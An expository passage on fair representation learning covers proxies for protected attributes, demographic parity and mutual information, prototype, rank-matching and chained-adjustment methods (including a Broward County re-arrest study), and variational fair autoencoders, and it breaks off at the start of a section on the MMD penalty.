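# Fair representation learning and its link to counterfactual fairness

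## What problem is a fair representation meant to solve?

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that transforms records about people before anyone uses them to make predictions. The transformed records should carry no information about a protected attribute, such as race or sex, but should still help decide who gets a loan or a job interview. The field began with a 2013 paper by the computer scientist Richard Zemel and colleagues. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) quotes their aim as to "lose any information that can identify" members of the protected group while "retaining as much other information as possible".

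### Why deleting the attribute fails

A hypothetical lender has applicants from two racial groups of equal size. To keep race out of its decisions, it deletes the race column from its records. It then approves only applicants from one postcode, because residents there have repaid more reliably. In the first group 80% of applicants live in that postcode, and in the second group 20% do. The lender therefore approves 80% of the first group and 20% of the second without looking at race. Someone who knows only an applicant's postcode can also guess their race correctly four times in five.

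The postcode is a proxy, a feature that carries information about the protected attribute without being that attribute. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) called deleting the protected attribute "fairness through blindness". They explained that it fails because other features often encode the attribute too, so a test on those features can have the same effect as a test on the attribute itself. Their best-known example is redlining, the practice of denying financial services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of color.

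Even if the lender deleted the postcode too, many other features could reveal the protected attribute. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, points out that a person's name can reveal sex or ethnicity. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, recall that Amazon's experimental hiring software reportedly penalised résumés that contained the word "women's". The attribute may also not be contained in any single column. Dwork and colleagues cite a study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the sexual preferences of his male friends on Facebook, so deleting his own stated preference would have hidden very little.

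Proxies also tend to be useful for legitimate reasons, as British car insurance shows. After the consumer group Citizens Advice raised concerns that people in areas with more minority ethnic residents pay more for cover, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British financial regulator, investigated. The FCA's *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales* reports large differences in both premiums and expected claims costs according to an area's share of minority ethnic residents. The gap in premiums was much smaller once the analysts accounted for individual risk and other characteristics of the area. An address is therefore a clue to both ethnicity and claims. An insurer that discards it to remove the clue to ethnicity also loses information about risk. A fair representation is an attempt to keep the information about risk while removing the information about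 ethnicity.

### Notation and definitions

A is the protected attribute, the characteristic a decision should not depend on. Many papers call it S. X stands for the other recorded features. Y is the outcome to predict, such as whether an applicant would repay, and Ŷ is a model's prediction of it. For simplicity, we assume the lender approves exactly those applicants for whom Ŷ = 1. Z is the representation, the transformed version of a person's data that later models receive in place of X.

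Two variables are statistically independent when knowing one does not change the probabilities of the other. Postcode and race are far from independent in the lender's data. Learning that an applicant lives in the favoured postcode raises the probability that she belongs to the first group from 50% to 80%.

Demographic parity is the requirement that the prediction be independent of the protected attribute. With two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, it amounts to equal approval rates:

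P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The lender misses this by 60 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a different criterion, equalized odds, which compares only people with the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Under equalized odds, applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do applicants who would default. A predictor can satisfy equalized odds and still violate demographic parity when the groups have different base rates, which here are the shares of each group that would repay. Suppose 60% of one group would repay and 40% of the other. A perfect predictor approves exactly those people, so it satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Hardt and colleagues count this as a serious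 flaw in demographic parity. They add that parity constrains only the approval rates, so a lender could satisfy it by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other at the same rate.

The last definition is a measure of how far two variables are from independence. The mutual information between Z and A is

I(Z; A) = Σ p(z, a) · log ( p(z, a) / (p(z) · p(a)) ),

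where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Each term compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur if the two variables had nothing to do with each other. The total is zero exactly when Z and A are independent. Between the lender's postcodes and race it comes to about 0.28 bits, out of the one bit that would settle which of two equal groups a person belongs to.

### Why an independent representation is enough

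The whole approach rests on one short proof. Suppose that Z is independent of A, and that whoever makes the prediction computes Ŷ from Z alone. Then for either group a,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z, A = a) · P(Z = z | A = a)

= Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = z) · P(Z = z)

= P(Ŷ = 1),

with the sums running over the values z. The second line drops A twice. It can go from the first factor because the prediction depends on nothing but z (a random element, such as a lottery among borderline cases, does no harm if it has no connection to A). It can go from the second factor because Z is independent of A. The last line no longer contains a, so both groups have the same approval rate, which is demographic parity.

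Suppose someone replaces the postcode with a code that is "high" for half of each group and "low" for the other half. A lender that approves everyone marked "high" approves 50% of both groups. If it also approves a random tenth of those marked "low", the rate rises to 55% in both. No rule based only on the code can make the two rates differ, even if it is designed to do so.

Mutual information gives a more general version of the same fact. The data pass through a chain,

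A → X → Z → Ŷ,

in which each stage depends only on the stage before it. For such a chain the data processing inequality holds:

I(A; Ŷ) ≤ I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X).

Later steps can lose information about A but cannot add any. The information that Z and Ŷ together hold about A equals I(A; Z), since Ŷ adds nothing once Z is known. It also equals I(A; Ŷ) plus whatever Z adds, which is never negative. So I(A; Ŷ) cannot exceed I(A; Z), and if I(A; Z) is zero, I(A; Ŷ) is too. Some methods feed A into the transformation along with X to cancel A's influence. Z can then hold more information about A than X does, but I(A; Ŷ) still cannot exceed I(A; Z), which is the inequality that matters for fairness.

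The proof assumes that the user works from Z alone, a condition that is easy to overlook. It does not cover a bank that matches the cleaned records it receives with the postcodes on its own application forms.

Real methods reach independence only approximately, so it helps to know how much damage a small remainder can do. McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, proved a limit. Take the best possible guess at A from the cleaned data, and average its error rates in the two groups. Then no decision based on those data can have a gap in approval rates larger than

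1 − 2 × (average error rate).

The best guess of a person's group from the lender's raw postcodes is wrong 20% of the time in each group, so the limit is 60 points, the same as the gap the lender produced. If cleaning raises the error to 45%, no user can create a gap of more than 10 points. Madras, Creager and colleagues derived an equivalent limit in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) for representations trained against an adversary, a second model that tries to predict A from Z. Both results assume the best possible guesser, and using a weak one makes the data look cleaner than they are.

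### The objective

Independence alone is trivial to achieve. Give every applicant the same code and Z reveals nothing about race, or about anything else. Methods therefore minimise a weighted sum, which Cerrato and colleagues write in this general form:

(1 − γ) × (error in predicting Y from Z) + γ × (information in Z about A)

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the method is ordinary machine learning without a fairness term, and at 1 the constant code is a perfect solution. If the prediction task is not yet known, the first term can instead measure how well X can be reconstructed from Z. Madras and colleagues include both, with separate weights for prediction, reconstruction and fairness. Mutual information is the natural choice for the fairness term in theory, but researchers have used many other measures of dependence, often because they are easier to estimate.

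How much accuracy or fairness we must give up when choosing the weight depends on the data. *Fair Sufficient Representation Learning* (Zhou, Ip and Huang, 2025) divides the relevant information into a part that concerns only Y, a part that concerns only A, and an overlap. If Y and A are independent, there is no overlap, and a representation can in principle keep everything about the outcome while revealing nothing about the group. If repayment rates differ between the groups, there is an overlap, and keeping it improves accuracy but reveals something about A. The weight determines how much of the overlap stays.

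### Why clean the data and not the classifier?

A lender could instead leave its data alone and correct the finished model. Hardt and colleagues do this by setting different approval thresholds for different groups. This is simpler and requires no change to training. But someone has to repeat the correction for every new model, the model's owner has to cooperate, and the decision-maker needs to know each applicant's A when deciding.

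Cleaning the data is useful when one party is trusted with A and others are not. Dwork and colleagues already distinguished between a trusted data owner and a vendor that wants to classify people. In their example, an advertising network sorted visitors to a website into 66 market segments, and a credit card company used the segments to choose which card to show each visitor. McNamara and colleagues describe a version with three parties. A credit bureau sees A and X and produces the cleaned data. A bank combines the cleaned data with its own records of who repaid. The bureau owes a guarantee of fairness to a government authority that oversees the arrangement. The bureau never needs to see the bank's repayment records, and the guarantee holds whatever the bank decides to predict.

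That last property matters most because a data owner often cannot know who will use the data or for what. Madras and colleagues distinguish an indifferent vendor, who cares only about accuracy, from an adversarial one, who tries to discriminate. A representation that stops the adversarial vendor from discriminating also constrains the indifferent one, who will not discriminate more effectively than a vendor who is trying to. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) formalize this by calling a representation fair up to a tolerance ε only if the gap in positive predictions stays below ε for every later model and task.

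This standard is demanding, and the choice of later model can matter a good deal. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares three kinds of classifier, each trained on raw income data from Alabama and on three cleaned versions. One cleaning method, which removes only linear correlation with the protected attribute, worked best when the classifier was also linear. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) had warned more generally that users with more powerful models than those used to clean the data may be able to recover the attribute.

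### Two different aims

Cerrato and colleagues separate two goals that researchers in the field often pursue together. The first is a fair allocation of outcomes, such as equal approval rates, and the second is an invariant representation, from which nobody can recover A. We check the first by looking at Ŷ and the second by looking at Z.

A method can equalize outcomes between groups without preventing later users of the data from discriminating. For example, a lender that holds complete records, including race, could hand out loans by lottery. Its approval rates would be equal, but the next user of the same records could still discriminate. The two goals become equivalent only when the allocation has to be fair for every possible user. If some value of Z is more common in one group than in the other, a user who approves exactly the people with that value creates a gap in approval rates.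 Parity for all users therefore requires Z to be fully independent of A.

Cerrato and colleagues doubt that a learned representation is the best tool for a single decision-maker who wants a fair allocation. Neural representations are hard to interpret, which is a drawback when the stakes are high, and better-understood methods exist. If the decision-maker may use A when deciding, correcting the finished classifier is provably optimal. Cerrato and colleagues think the distinctive promise of fair representation learning is an invariant representation that a trusted party can release to strangers. That promise is also harder to keep, because a single capable recipient can break it.

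Everything so far compares groups, but a rejected applicant from the second group may also ask whether the lender would have approved her if she had belonged to the first group, with all the differences in her life that might have followed. Equal approval rates do not answer this, since they only compare her with other people. Counterfactual fairness requires that her prediction would have been the same in that case. Researchers disagree about whether a representation that is independent of A can ensure this.

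## How can recorded features be adjusted until they reveal nothing about the group?

The oldest methods for making fair representations use no neural networks. One replaces each person's record with a short summary, and others keep the columns but change the numbers in them. All require A for everyone in the training data, because they have to measure the differences between groups to cancel them.

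### Prototypes

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, place a small number K of invented people, called prototypes, among the real ones. A prototype has a value for every feature, just as a person does. The method describes each real person only by how close she is to each prototype. For a person x and prototypes v₁, …, v_K,

P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j)),

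where d is the squared distance, with a learned weight on each feature. An applicant might come out as 60% the first prototype, 30% the second and 10% the third. Each prototype also has a score w_k between 0 and 1, and a person's prediction is the average of the scores, weighted by her percentages. If the three scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, this applicant gets a prediction of 0.70.

Training moves the prototypes and adjusts the scores to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

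L = c₁ · L_parity + c₂ · L_reconstruction + c₃ · L_prediction

- L_parity takes the average percentage for each prototype in each group and adds up the differences. It is zero when both groups use every prototype equally.
- L_reconstruction rebuilds each person's record as a mixture of prototypes and adds up the squared errors.
- L_prediction penalises the model for giving the true outcome a low probability.

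If both groups use the three prototypes in the proportions 30%, 40% and 30%, the average prediction is 0.5 in both. A later user can give the prototypes any other set of scores, and the two averages will still be equal.

However, equal averages are weaker than independence. For example, two prototypes might have scores of 1 and 0. Everyone in one group matches each prototype 50%. In the other group, half the people match the first prototype almost perfectly and half match the second almost perfectly. Both groups use the two prototypes equally on average, so the average prediction is 0.5 in each. But a lender that approves everyone with a prediction above 0.6 approves nobody in one group and half of the other. The guarantee for independent representations holds if the lender receives a single prototype, drawn at random according to each person's percentages, but not if it receives the percentages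 themselves.

Zemel and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The German credit data classify 1,000 bank customers as good or bad risks, with age as the protected attribute. The Adult data cover 45,222 people from a census, with sex as the protected attribute and an income above $50,000 as the outcome. The Heritage Health data cover 147,473 patients, each described by 1,157 features. The task is to predict whether a patient will spend any days in hospital in a given year, and the protected attribute is being over 65.

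On all three datasets, the method made the gap between the groups' average predictions very small while keeping accuracy fairly high. Overall it did better than two earlier fair classifiers, one of which kept the gap small on the Adult data but did poorly on the much larger health data. The method also gave more consistent predictions to people with similar records. On the Adult test data, the largest difference in how often men and women used any prototype was 0.0027, about a quarter of a percentage point.

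They also checked whether the representation could be reused for another task. They removed age from the Adult records, trained the prototypes on income as before, and then predicted age from the prototype percentages. Compared with predictions from the raw features, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the gap between the sexes shrank by more than 97%. But the new predictor was linear, and a linear predictor gives both sexes the same average prediction whenever they have the same average prototype percentages. Later researchers tested the method against stronger predictors.

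The method can give the two groups different feature weights. Zemel and colleagues imagine that high grades in economics predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sports predicts it in another. A single measure of similarity would be inaccurate for one of the communities. On the Adult data, the weight for having never married differed most between the sexes.

However, a prototype is a coarse summary. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) call the method "fair clustering" and note that its learned representations are essentially categorical.

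### Matching ranks across groups

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) keep the original columns. They start from the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a selection process can be unlawful because of its results, even if nobody intended to discriminate. As a rule of thumb, regulators see a problem if one group's selection rate is at most 80% of the other's.

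They first worked out when data are clean enough to make such a result impossible. Suppose a decision selects a share β of the disadvantaged group. It can break the 80% rule only if someone can guess A from the features with an average error rate of

1/2 − β/8

or less. For β = 40% the threshold is 45%. If even the best guess is wrong more often than that, no decision that selects 40% of the disadvantaged group can break the rule. For β = 4% the threshold rises to 49.5%, so data for a highly selective employer have to be almost perfectly clean.

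If the data fail this test, the remedy is to match ranks. The procedure finds a person's rank on a feature within her own group, then replaces her value with the one at the same rank in a compromise distribution that lies between the groups' distributions.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate this with invented scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test. Women's scores have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men's have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are each two standard deviations above their group's mean, so they outrank about 98% of their group. Both receive a compromise score of 625, halfway between their original scores. Doing this at every rank gives both sexes the same distribution, with mean 475 and standard deviation 75, so the adjusted score contains no information about sex. The ranking within each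 sex stays the same.

They compare this to the University of Texas's policy of admitting the top tenth of every high school class in the state. That policy also ranks people within groups, but it groups them by school instead of by the protected attribute.

The user can also repair the data partially, by moving each value a fraction λ of the way to its fully repaired value. With λ = 0.5, the woman's score becomes 687.5 and the man's 562.5. This leaves some information about sex in the data in exchange for more accuracy.

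The loss of accuracy from a full repair varied widely between datasets. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the average of the error rates for the two outcomes, so guessing scores 50%. On the Adult data, a full repair for sex lowered the score from about 74% to 72%. On the German credit data, a full repair for age lowered it from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing. They suspect the difference lies in the data, because other fair methods lost accuracy in the same way. Repairing the Adult data for both race and sex lowered accuracy about as much as the more damaging of the two repairs did alone.

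They also report better accuracy than the prototype method at every level of fairness. Part of that advantage may come from their logistic regression rather than the repair. Even on unrepaired data, it was fairer and more accurate than the one Zemel and colleagues used as a baseline, possibly because it gave equal weight to both outcomes.

The procedure works only on features whose values can be ordered, so the experiments dropped columns such as occupation. It also repairs each feature separately, which does not ensure that the features together are independent of A.

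### From ranks to the pooled distribution

In *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, Johndrow and Lum (2017) aimed to lift the restriction to single features and to handle counts and binary features properly. Their revised version, Johndrow and Lum (2019), has a new simulation and recalculated results.

For a single continuous feature X, their map is again a match of ranks. Let F_a(x) be the share of group a with a value of at most x, and let G be the same function for a target distribution that both groups should end up with. The adjusted value is

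Z = G⁻¹( F_A(X) ).

The inner function turns a value into a rank within the person's own group, and G⁻¹ turns the rank back into a value. In one of their examples, X is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 4 in group 0 and 5 in group 1. Someone in group 1 with X = 6 is at rank 0.84. If the target is a normal distribution with mean 4.5 and standard deviation 1, her new value is 5.5. A member of group 0 with X = 5 has the same rank in his group, so his new value is also 5.5.

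Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group, by construction. Z depends only on the rank, so it has the same distribution G in every group and is therefore independent of A. In this example, the correlation between Z and the original feature is still 0.89.

Johndrow and Lum recommend using the distribution of X pooled across all groups as the target. In the example, this would change the 6 to about 5.6. The column as a whole then keeps its original distribution, so an analyst can still see, for example, how prior arrests vary across the population.

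### Why this changes the data least

The map also disturbs the data as little as possible, in a sense that comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Let the cost of moving a person from x to z be |x − z|^q for some q of at least 1. Suppose two people have the values 1 and 2, and the available new values are 3 and 5. With squared distances, keeping the two in order costs 2² + 3² = 13, while letting them swap places costs 4² + 1² = 17. With plain distances both plans cost 5. Swapping never helps, so the cheapest plan keeps everyone in order, and matching ranks does exactly that. Its total cost is

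∫ |F_a⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)|^q du,

with u running over the ranks from 0 to 1. The q-th root of this integral is called the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. For q = 1 it is also known as the earth mover's distance, and the compromise distribution of Feldman and colleagues minimises the sum of these distances to the groups.

Small changes are useful because a later model that is linear in the features cannot lose much accuracy from them. However, the guarantee applies only to one feature at a time and a fixed target. In the example with means of 4 and 5, the normal target with mean 4.5 moves everyone by only 0.5. This is a smaller move in squared distance than the pooled distribution requires, but the pooled distribution is chosen for convenience. Some researchers also use transport maps to define what a person's record would have been in another group, which requires much stronger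 assumptions.

### A random draw for counts and binary features

Rank matching fails when many people share the same value. Suppose a third of group 0 and two thirds of group 1 have a criminal record. If the procedure gives everyone with a record one new value and everyone without a record another, the new values reveal as much about the group as the old ones did.

Johndrow and Lum solve this by giving tied people different ranks at random. In group 1, people without a record occupy the ranks from 0 to 1/3, and those with a record occupy the rest, up to 1. Each person draws a rank at random from her interval. Half the pooled population has a record, so anyone who draws a rank above 1/2 receives a 1 and everyone else receives a 0. A member of group 1 with a record therefore keeps it with probability 3/4. In group 0, everyone with a record keeps it, and a quarter of those without one acquire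 it. Half of each group ends up with a 1. The same procedure works for counts, where each value has its own interval of ranks.

Two people in the same group with identical records can receive different adjusted ones. To reduce the role of chance, Johndrow and Lum make 50 adjusted copies of the data and average each person's predictions across them. Each copy on its own is independent of A, but averaging across copies can bring back information about A. For example, if a model outputs the adjusted feature, the average over many copies is 0.75 or 0 for members of group 1, and 1 or 0.25 for members of group 0. The two groups have the same mean, but anyone who sees a person's average can tell which group she belongs to.

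### Why one feature at a time is not enough

Suppose a lender's applicants live either north or south of a river and either rent or own their homes, with all four combinations equally common. The northern renters and southern owners all belong to group 1. The northern owners and southern renters all belong to group 0. Half of each group lives in the north, and half of each group rents, so neither feature alone reveals anything about A. Together they determine it completely. In terms of mutual information,

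I(location; A) = 0, I(home; A) = 0, but I(location, home; A) = 1 bit.

Matching ranks one feature at a time leaves these data unchanged, because each feature already has the same distribution in both groups. A lender could still approve all of group 1 and none of group 0 by approving northern renters and southern owners. The method of Feldman and colleagues removes only the pairwise dependence between each feature and the group. According to Chouldechova and Roth, Johndrow and Lum extended the method to achieve joint independence and to handle discrete features and continuous protected attributes.

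### The chain of conditional models

The solution is to adjust the features in sequence and to compute each rank among people who share both the same group and the same adjusted values so far:

Z₁ = G₁⁻¹( F(X₁ | A) )

Z₂ = G₂⁻¹( F(X₂ | A, Z₁) )

Z_j = G_j⁻¹( F(X_j | A, Z₁, …, Z_{j−1}) )

Here F(X_j | …) is the person's rank on feature j among people with the same values of everything after the bar, and G_j is the target for feature j. In criminal justice data, Z₁ might be age adjusted for race. Z₂ is then based on the person's rank by number of prior offences among people of the same race and adjusted age.

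The proof that this works takes two steps. For any fixed values of A and the earlier adjusted features, the rank is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. Z_j therefore has the distribution G_j whatever those values are, so it is independent of all of them together. By the chain rule of probability,

p(z₁, …, z_p | a) = p(z₁ | a) · p(z₂ | a, z₁) · … · p(z_p | a, z₁, …, z_{p−1})

= p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z_p).

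The last line does not contain a, so the whole set of adjusted features is independent of A. Any prediction made from those features alone therefore satisfies demographic parity.

The chain can destroy information, as the example of the applicants by the river shows. Location comes first and stays unchanged. In the second step, group and location together determine whether someone rents, so everyone with the same group and location is tied. Each person therefore draws a random rank from the full interval between 0 and 1, and the adjusted home column becomes a series of coin flips. The data no longer reveal A, but they have also lost all information about who rents and who owns. In the opposite order, they would have lost location instead. The adjusted features are independent of A in any order, but the order affects which information survives, and the guarantee of the smallest possible change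 does not extend to several features.

The final line of the proof also shows that the adjusted features are independent of each other, which is more than fairness requires. For example, if older defendants tend to have more prior offences within every race, the chain removes that pattern too.

Each step depends on A and on every earlier adjusted feature, so despite its name, the procedure is not in general a Markov chain, in which each step depends only on the one before it. If an irrelevant column, such as a coin flip, came between location and home, a rule that used only the group and the previous column would adjust home given the group and the coin. That rule would leave home unchanged, and location and home together would still determine the group. Johndrow and Lum take the idea of a chain of conditional models from multiple imputation, a technique for filling in missing data.

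### A simulation

Nobody knows the true conditional distributions, so an analyst has to estimate them with regressions. To test this, Johndrow and Lum simulated 10,000 cases with a binary A and two features. The first feature was normal, with a mean that depended on A. The second was binary, with a probability that depended on A and on the person's rank on the first. The outcome depended on both features in ways that differed between the groups. They then fitted a linear model that left out A and predicted the outcome from each of three versions of the features.

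With the original features, the two groups had clearly different distributions of predictions. Adjusting each feature separately narrowed the difference, but one group still had many more high predictions. Chained adjustment made the two distributions almost indistinguishable. In the earlier simulation by Johndrow and Lum, where the second feature was a count, separate adjustment also left one group with a longer tail of high predictions, and chained adjustment again removed the difference.

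### Re-arrest in Broward County

The main application uses records from Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica collected for its 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The outcome is re-arrest within two years of release, and race is the protected attribute. The six features are age, sex, the number of adult prior offences, and the numbers of juvenile felony, misdemeanour and other charges. All six were associated with race, most strongly the number of adult priors.

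Johndrow and Lum adjusted age first, then adult priors, the three juvenile counts and finally sex. They chose a separate regression for each step after the first, such as a count model that allows for many zeros. Afterwards they checked the associations between pairs of variables, and most had fallen to nearly zero. This check cannot detect a combination of features that reveals race, as the example of the applicants by the river shows. Johndrow and Lum claim success only for "two-way interactions".

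They then predicted re-arrest with two classifiers, a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and a logistic regression. Using the original features but not race, both classifiers predicted much higher risks for African American defendants. With the adjusted features, the distributions of predicted risk were nearly identical across races.

Accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), hardly changed. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who was re-arrested than to one who was not. It fell from 0.72 to 0.71 for the random forest and also fell very little for the logistic regression. The developer of COMPAS reported an AUC of 0.70 for its own tool on the same data.

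The overall figure hides larger changes within each group. The random forest's results are as follows if a predicted risk above 50% counts as high:

| Group (the dataset's terms) | Labelled high risk, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 47% → 40% | 67% → 66% | 28% → 23% |
| Caucasian | 25% → 39% | 69% → 65% | 14% → 28% |
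| Hispanic | 27% → 42% | 72% → 70% | 15% → 28% |

The false positive rate is the share of people labelled high risk among those whom the police did not re-arrest. After the adjustment, this rate was more similar across groups, but mostly because it roughly doubled for Caucasian and Hispanic defendants. The gap in re-arrest rates between African American and Caucasian defendants labelled high risk also widened, from 71% versus 64% before the adjustment to 73% versus 54% after it.

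### The case for independence

Whether these changes are errors or corrections depends on what re-arrest measures. ProPublica criticised COMPAS because, among people who were not re-arrested, it wrongly flagged 45% of African Americans and 24% of Caucasians. The developer replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Johndrow and Lum object that both sides treat re-arrest as a fair measure of re-offence. They cite research finding that police arrest African American drug users at several times the rate of Caucasian drug users, although the two groups use drugs at roughly the same rate. A model trained on arrests cannot distinguish people who commit more crimes from people whom police watch more closely.

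Correcting the arrest data would require the true rates of offending, which are very hard to establish, and different methods of estimating them often give opposite answers. Johndrow and Lum conclude that it is most reasonable to assume that risk is independent of race and to require that the predictions be independent of race too. In the 2017 version, they call equal risk a "null hypothesis", to keep until there is adequate evidence against it.

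This argument depends on two assumptions that cannot be tested with the Broward data. The first is that the true distribution of risk is the same for every race. Biased policing is good evidence that the measured gap is wrong, but it does not establish that the real gap is zero, and Johndrow and Lum accept that real differences in offending could also produce different arrest rates. The second is that re-arrest is an unbiased measure among people of the same race. Johndrow and Lum state this assumption and admit it may be false. If police patrol poor neighbourhoods more heavily, a poor defendant will look riskier than a richer one of the same race who behaves the same way. Adjusting for race does not correct this, so Johndrow and Lum suggest treating characteristics like poverty as protected attributes too.

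An AUC of 0.71 measures how well the model predicts arrests, which Johndrow and Lum consider a flawed target. It provides little evidence of how well the model predicts crime, before or after the adjustment.

Johndrow and Lum suggest that officials who do not want predictions to be fully independent of race adjust only the features that a biased process may have produced, such as the number of prior arrests, and leave age unchanged. Predictions would still differ somewhat by race, because age is associated with race in these data.

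### Using the method

Johndrow and Lum describe an arrangement like the one with the credit bureau, in which a trusted party adjusts the data and developers who never see anyone's race return a finished model. Whoever runs the risk assessment must then know each new defendant's race to adjust that person's features before applying the model.

Labelling the same share of each group as high risk would be a simpler way to equalise rates, but Johndrow and Lum argue that this does not work well for a continuous protected attribute, such as parental income in university admissions, because someone would have to cut it into bands and people near the edge of a band would lose out. The method also becomes difficult when several protected attributes combine into many small groups. The chain handles both cases because a regression can include any number of protected attributes of any type.

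The quality of those regressions limits the method. If one omits an important interaction, information about A stays in the data. Johndrow and Lum therefore advise against automating the process and expect most applications to have few features. An analyst can check six regressions by hand, but not the 1,157 that the Heritage Health data would need. Aliverti, Lum and colleagues later addressed data with many features in *Removing the influence of a group variable in high-dimensional predictive modelling*.

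## How does a variational autoencoder separate a person's features from the protected attribute?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the hand-checked regressions of rank matching with two neural networks trained on all the columns together. The first network compresses each record into a few hidden numbers, and the second rebuilds the record from them. In the fair version, the second network also takes the protected attribute A as an input, so the hidden numbers do not have to contain it.

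### The ordinary autoencoder

Kingma and Welling introduced the VAE in 2013. It assumes that every record arose in two steps. First, a hidden code z came from a simple distribution called the prior, p(z), usually a standard normal in each dimension. Then the record x came from a distribution p(x | z) that depends on the code. A neural network called the decoder computes p(x | z).

To represent a person, we have to run this process backwards, from the record to the code behind it. The exact calculation is intractable when the decoder is a neural network, so a second network, the encoder, approximates it. For each record the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The person's code is then a random draw,

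z = μ + σ · ε, with ε standard normal.

We write q(z | x) for the distribution of this draw. All the randomness is in ε, so training can improve μ and σ in small steps, as in any other neural network.

Ideally, training would choose the networks that give the observed records the highest probability p(x). But p(x) is an average over all possible codes, which is too costly to compute. Training therefore maximises a lower bound:

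log p(x) = log E_q[ p(x | z) · p(z) / q(z | x) ]

≥ E_q[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ p(z) )

Here E_q is the average over codes drawn from the encoder. The second line follows because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality).

The first term of the bound measures reconstruction. It is high when the decoder can rebuild the record from the code. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. For a code with one dimension it equals

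½ · ( μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² ).

An encoder that outputs μ = 0 and σ = 1 for everyone has a KL penalty of zero, but its codes contain no information about anyone. A precise and unusual code, such as μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, has a penalty of about 3.8. Including a detail in the code is therefore worthwhile only if it improves the reconstruction by more than it increases the penalty.

### Giving the decoder the protected attribute

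Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, gave A to both networks. The record now has two separate sources, the code and the protected attribute:

z ~ p(z), x ~ p(x | z, a)

The training bound changes only slightly:

log p(x | a) ≥ E_q[ log p(x | z, a) ] − KL( q(z | x, a) ‖ p(z) )

The prior p(z) does not depend on a, so under the model, codes have the same distribution in every group. The divergence penalty also discourages the encoder from storing A. Storing it would increase the divergence without improving the reconstruction, because the decoder already has A.

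A case with one feature shows what the encoder learns. Suppose

x = z + 2a + noise,

where z and the noise are independent and both standard normal, and a is 0 or 1. Members of group 1 score two points higher on average. To infer someone's z, first subtract 2a, which leaves z plus noise. Both have the same variance, so on average half of the remainder is z. The mean of z given x and a is therefore

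(x − 2a) / 2,

with a variance of ½. A person with x = 3 in group 1 and a person with x = 1 in group 0 both get 0.5. Each is one point above the average of their own group, so the outcome here is much like rank matching.

The codes also have the same distribution in both groups. Within each group, the mean codes have a variance of ½ and the random draw adds another ½, so the codes are standard normal, like the prior. An ordinary VAE with a linear decoder and the same noise would have to encode the difference between the groups in z. If the groups were equally large, it would give the same two people mean codes of about 0.94 and 0.

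*Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) states that, with ideal networks and optimal training, the representation Z and the protected attribute A are independent by construction. Real networks and data fall short of this ideal.

### When the outcome and the attribute are correlated

The example assumes that z has the same distribution in both groups. Suppose z measures financial reliability and averages 1 in group 1 and 0 in group 0. The decoder can learn a larger shift, x = z + 3a + noise, and the codes will again have the same distribution in both groups. But the model has then attributed a real difference in reliability to A, and Z no longer contains it. Louizos and colleagues warn that when Y and A are correlated, training without labels can produce codes that are random or degenerate with respect to Y.

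They therefore use the label in training, through a second layer of hidden variables. The code z now has two sources of its own, the outcome y and a variable v that covers whatever y does not explain:

y ~ p(y), v ~ p(v), z ~ p(z | v, y), x ~ p(x | z, a)

The encoder reverses these steps. It infers z from x and a, then y from z, and finally v from z and y. For a person whose outcome is known, the bound is, up to a constant,

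L = E_q[ log p(x | z, a) ] − E_q[ log q(z | x, a) − log p(z | v, y) ] − KL( q(v | z, y) ‖ p(v) ).

When a person's outcome y is missing, the model averages over its own predictions of y, so it can also learn from unlabelled records. Training adds a reward, α · log q(y | z), for correctly predicting the known outcomes from z.

Information about A can also enter the code through the label y. The model assumes that y and A are independent, but they may be correlated in the data. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, a code that reveals who would repay lets anyone guess a person's group correctly 60% of the time. The prior cannot prevent this because it is an assumption of the model, and a large enough gain in predicting y can outweigh the penalty for departing from it.

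### The MMD penalty

To counter the leak, Louizos and colleagues penalise any difference between the two groups' codes. They measure the difference by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two samples. It relies on a kernel k, a function that is 1 for identical codes and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

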